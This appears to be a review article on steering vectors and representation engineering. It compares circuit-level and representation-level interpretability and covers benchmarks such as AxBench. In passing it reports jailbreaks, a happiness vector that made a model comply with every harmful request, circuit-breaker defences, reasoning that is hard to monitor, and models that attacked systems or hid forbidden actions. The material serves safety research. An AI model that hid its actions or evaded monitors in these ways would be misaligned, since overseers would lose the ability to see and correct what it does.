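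On Vicuna-13B, the conditional operation had a modest advantage over plain addition. Under the nonsensical jailbreak, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 16% to 83% with the conditional operation and to 81% with addition. Under a handwritten jailbreak, it rose from 65% to 84% with the conditional operation and to 78% with addition. Without any jailbreak, both methods made the model less helpful, reducing the share of harmless instructions it followed from 94% to 88% with the conditional operation and to 86% with addition.

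### Four tests for a direction

A direction may predict a concept without having any influence on the output. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend four kinds of experiment:

- *Correlation:* does the reading predict the concept, including on unfamiliar data?
- *Manipulation:* does strengthening or weakening the activity along the direction change the behaviour, compared with a baseline?
- *Termination:* does performance suffer when the activity is gone? If so, the activity is necessary.
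- *Recovery:* if researchers remove the concept completely and then put back only this activity, does performance return? If so, the activity is sufficient.

*Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* illustrates the tests with utility, meaning how pleasant or desirable a situation is. The researchers tested Llama 2 13B Chat on pairs of scenarios, one better than the other. For correlation, they measured how often the reading picked the better scenario. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off partway, had the model continue each one with the vector added and with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether adding the vector gave the more positive continuation. For termination, they projected out the direction and measured how much accuracy fell. They did not report a recovery test for utility.

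Five methods of finding the direction gave different results. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, gave the most accurate readings, but adding or subtracting its direction barely changed what the model wrote. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from that for "Love" gave a direction that did well in the correlation and manipulation tests, but in the third test, projecting it out caused no noticeable loss. The difference between the average activations for good and bad scenarios did best overall. Principal component analysis and a clustering method, neither of which needs labels, also had clear effects in all three tests.

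A small example shows how a good classifier can be a poor steering vector. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is unrelated noise. The direction (1, −1) recovers c exactly, because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. But changing c moves the activation only along (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) also changes the second number, which is unrelated to the concept.

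The researchers applied a similar check to memorised text. Llama 2 13B completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a memorisation vector reduced this to 47.6% when the vector came from quotations and 37.9% when it came from the openings of literary works. Using vectors with their numbers shuffled, which keeps their length but not their direction, left the rate at 85% or higher. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%, so the vector affected recitation far more than this kind of factual knowledge. Adding the vectors, which would be expected to increase recitation, instead lowered the rate slightly, to 81.6% and 84.5%.

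### Does a working direction represent the model's concept?

Even a direction with a strong effect may change more than the concept it is named after. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to Llama 2 13B Chat, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%, while a sadness vector left it at 0%. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a geometric reason to expect such side effects: when independent concepts outnumber the dimensions, as in superposition, changing one inevitably affects others.

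One concept may also correspond to several directions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering at the same strength to four models while they answered questionnaires about their attitude to risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the models' self-reports were largely separate from those that changed their behavior, so a vector labeled "risk-taking" could change one and have little effect on the other.

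The design of the transformer also does not guarantee that additive steering will work. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the layers after an added vector compute their outputs nonlinearly from the altered stream. The final activation is therefore not the original activation plus the vector or any simple function of the vector. Additive steering often works, but only experiments can establish when it does.

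Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested how far the hypothesis can fail, focusing on two ideas from a 2024 clarification by Chris Olah of Anthropic. *Intensity as scaling* means that a larger multiple of a direction represents more of the same feature. *Composition as addition* means that the sum of two directions represents both features together. If both held, doubling a cheerfulness vector would make the text more cheerful, and adding a formality vector would make it cheerful and formal.

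Hewitt found a single vector that, at each of four strengths, steers a language model towards only one of four different tasks, such as writing responses with negative sentiment. This contradicts the idea that scaling a vector changes the intensity of a single concept. In another experiment, two vectors each steer the model towards a different task, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated third task. This contradicts the idea that adding vectors combines their concepts.

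Earlier counterexamples to linear representation were milder or further from ordinary use than Hewitt's experiments, which use common language models and common steering goals. As Hewitt notes, other researchers had found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, but linear methods can still read such a ring. Researchers had also found clearly nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences.

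Hewitt made these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting their numbers step by step until they had the desired effects. One objection is that, with thousands of numbers to adjust and many nonlinear layers downstream, this search might find a vector that the model would never produce while processing real text. Reading vectors and mean differences come from the model's own activations, so they might be better evidence of how it represents a concept.

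Hewitt sees no reason to regard mean differences, or the directions found by sparse autoencoders, as more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and the trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of "natural" may exist, but thinks anyone who considers the distinction important should provide one and show that it excludes the counterexamples.

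Better steering is a good reason to use trained vectors for control, but it only partly answers the objection, because a vector can steer a model effectively without being the one the model uses to represent the concept. The experiments show that successful steering is weak evidence about representation. Hewitt's four-task vector would pass a manipulation test for any one of its tasks if researchers tried only the strength that matches that task. Trying a range of strengths would reveal its other tasks, and researchers can use the termination and recovery tests to check separately whether the model depends on the direction.

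Hewitt also concedes that some directions may be truly linear, which is all that the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis requires. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites earlier work finding that when a concept's representation is linear, steering raises the concept's log-probability linearly. The effects are harder to predict when the representation has another shape. For safety work, Hewitt recommends judging each intervention by rigorous tests of its effects rather than assuming linearity in advance.

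## Should models be explained from circuits up or from representations down?

Zou and colleagues present their methods as part of a broader argument about how to understand neural networks, based on two views of the brain from neuroscience. On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, thinking results from circuits of connected individual neurons. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, it results from patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to the first view and representation engineering to the second. They think the Sherringtonian view has worked for explaining simple mechanisms but less well for higher-level cognition, where they find the Hopfieldian view more promising.

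### The case for working from the top down

Their main reason for expecting the same of language models is emergence: a complex system can have properties that none of its parts has. In principle, someone could work out what a program does from its assembly code, or explain human psychology from neurotransmitters, but it is usually more useful to study programs and minds at their own level. Zou (2024), in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, used the example of the ideal gas law,

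PV = nRT,

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). The law predicts how the gas will behave without following a single molecule, and Zou hopes to find rules of this kind for neural networks.

Zou also complained that interpretability research on small models and narrow tasks has had little effect on how people monitor and control the systems they actually use. As a contrast, Zou presented circuit breakers, which despite their name come from representation engineering. This method trains a model to disrupt activations that lead towards harmful output, which can stop a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has got past the model's refusals. In a public contest, some models with circuit breakers resisted jailbreaking for a month, while participants jailbroke all the other models within about an hour. Zou's own company, Gray Swan AI, ran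 the contest, and the participants had no access to the models' weights.

Zou and colleagues still wanted research at both levels, with "staircases" between them. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), however, Hendrycks (one of Zou's co-authors) and Hiscott recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will not work out.

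Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that an advanced model is too large to be captured by an explanation a person can keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If so short a text captured the model's behaviour, a much simpler model could presumably do the same work. Researchers could summarise the model's main features, but the summary would leave out the edge cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often arise in those cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott also consider the field's record poor and point out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers.

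### How well do these arguments hold up?

The gas law works because a gas contains a huge number of nearly identical molecules, whose individual differences average out. The parts of a trained network have different jobs, so a few large-scale quantities may not be enough to predict its behaviour. Steering has not produced a law of comparable precision, since a vector can move many individual answers the wrong way.

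Physicists can also derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, and the derivation shows when the law will fail, for example at high pressure. Circuit research could similarly explain why steering works and show when it will fail. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behaviour.

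The argument from removed layers goes back to a 2016 study, which found that ResNets, image-recognition networks whose layers also add their outputs to a running sum, still work well when individual layers are removed. Later studies found similar robustness in language models. Zou and colleagues consider it incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But a circuit can contain backups, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. This redundancy makes circuits harder to find, because removing a part that has a backup changes little. It also counts against the idea that every part is indispensable, but circuit researchers do not need to believe that.

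The argument from size is stronger, at least against the goal of explaining a whole model. It has less force against explanations of particular behaviours, which don't require anyone to understand the whole model at once. Engineers, for example, can look up how any part of an airliner works without memorising its design.

But even a single prediction may need a long explanation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a model that uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and set the others to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep loss within the same limit.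 From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so if these neurons are the units of explanation, explanations get longer as models grow.

The objection about edge cases applies to representation engineering too. An honesty vector is a few thousand numbers, so it also drastically simplifies a very large model. The lie and immorality detectors built by Zou's group both gave false alarms. Hendrycks and Hiscott want developers to set safety objectives and check directly in a model's representations whether it meets them. Those checks would depend on detectors like these. A developer can tolerate a known error rate, but the error rate on rare inputs is hard to measure.

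Their list of failures mixes circuit research with other methods. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most for a decision, and do not trace circuits at all. Two of the other cases are more relevant:

- In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
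- In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

One argument against saliency maps is that they barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that this problem is widespread. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The scientists deliberately didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons, so standard analyses found areas of its brain that appeared to predict social emotions. Similarly, sparse autoencoders, probing and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Probing, which trains a classifier on activations,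 is closely related to reading vectors, so neither side can rely on an explanation just because it looks convincing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing explanations against explicit alternatives and reporting the uncertainty. Raj's comparison of steering vectors with random vectors and shuffled labels is a simple test of this kind.

### Does changing a behaviour explain it?

An experiment can show that adding a vector makes a model more honest without showing how the model produces that direction in ordinary use, or how later layers turn it into words. Zou and colleagues associate the top-down approach with functional explanations, which describe what a state does, and the bottom-up approach with mechanistic ones. A functional explanation can be enough to predict behaviour, but it doesn't answer questions about the intermediate steps.

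Circuit tracing has answered one such question in a production model. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ends in "rabbit", and they found that it already represented "rabbit" and other possible rhymes at the end of the first line. A steering vector might have changed the rhyme without showing when the model selected it. The result also weakens Zou's complaint that such research is confined to small models, although one couplet is a narrow task.

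Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different method. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description earned a higher reward when the rebuilt activation had a smaller error. The description of the activation at the end of the couplet's first line mentioned a rabbit.

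To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. When they added this vector at sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet in "rabbit" and most often ended it in "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time. Here they used the vector to test an explanation, which is a more modest use than treating the vector as the explanation. The descriptions usually get the theme right, but they can also contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions.

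### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simple directions, prompting and finetuning. It tested them on two layers each of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each layer had 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from a public list of labels for existing sparse autoencoders. The methods other than sparse autoencoders had up to 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, which were answers that included the concept, and the models' ordinary answers served as negative examples.

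In the detection test, each method had to tell texts with the concept from texts without it, including some that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model followed ten everyday instructions while the method tried to work the concept into the answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

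3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer that is all about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the instruction therefore scores nothing. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
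|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning of representations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (finetuning of weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

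Prompting steered best, and its lead was larger on the 9B model. The simple mean difference beat sparse autoencoders at both detection and steering, but LAT, the reading method from Zou's group, steered worse than sparse autoencoders. This version of LAT paired activations from ordinary answers, without the question template that Zou and colleagues had found important, so the comparison probably understates what LAT can do. Good detection again did not guarantee good steering, since the linear classifier was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering.

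These results do not settle whether models should be explained from circuits up or from representations down, because no method in the comparison traced a circuit. Steering with a sparse autoencoder adds one of its directions to the model's activations, just as steering with a mean difference adds the difference vector. An automated system had labeled the autoencoders' directions, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the autoencoders' low score.

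In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that explanation by labeling the directions differently. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball", and measured how closely each direction's activity matched each tag. After filtering out rare tags and directions with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. On Gemma-2-9B, sparse autoencoders then steered about as well as the LoRA reference on several forums, but still less well than prompting.

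Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call this a partial rebuttal. They took the LoRA score from the original benchmark and did not train LoRA on their new topics. Prompting scored higher on these topics than on the old labels, perhaps because the topics are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. They also kept only the best matches, so their result does not show how well a sparse autoencoder would do on a concept someone else chose. They describe steering with the autoencoder's features as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products, since it can confirm what a feature does.

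### Circuit researchers take up steering

In 2026, Sofroniew and co-workers at Anthropic found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correlate with 171 human emotion concepts. The directions are arranged roughly as in a standard map of human emotions, which places emotions by pleasantness and intensity. Steering along these directions changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic is known for circuit research, but the study's method is close to that of Zou's group, which had also read and steered emotions.

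Other researchers have returned to individual neurons. Arora and Wu, who also led the work on AxBench, and their colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly on the neurons. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that described neurons with several unrelated meanings, and now thinks that researchers misread the evidence. According to the essay, ordinary improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1 make at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, when almost none were before.

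In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled from open models, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

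Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because the input determines how much of its fixed vector the neuron adds. GPT-6 Astra's edit of the small Qwen model changed vectors of this kind.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* applies this idea by picking neurons according to what activates them and what they add, with no further training or labeled examples. These neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. A neuron can thus be both part of a circuit and a ready-made steering vector, so the same experiment can serve both approaches.

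### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

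One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that inspect activations could catch what the text leaves out. Another reason is that some models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what those models were "thinking" at the time.

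Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and others on the team described turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

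These changes support Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about complete explanations, but they do not show that representation engineering is the better alternative. Translating activations into text can bring up things that nobody thought to look for, unlike reading along a direction for a concept chosen in advance. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
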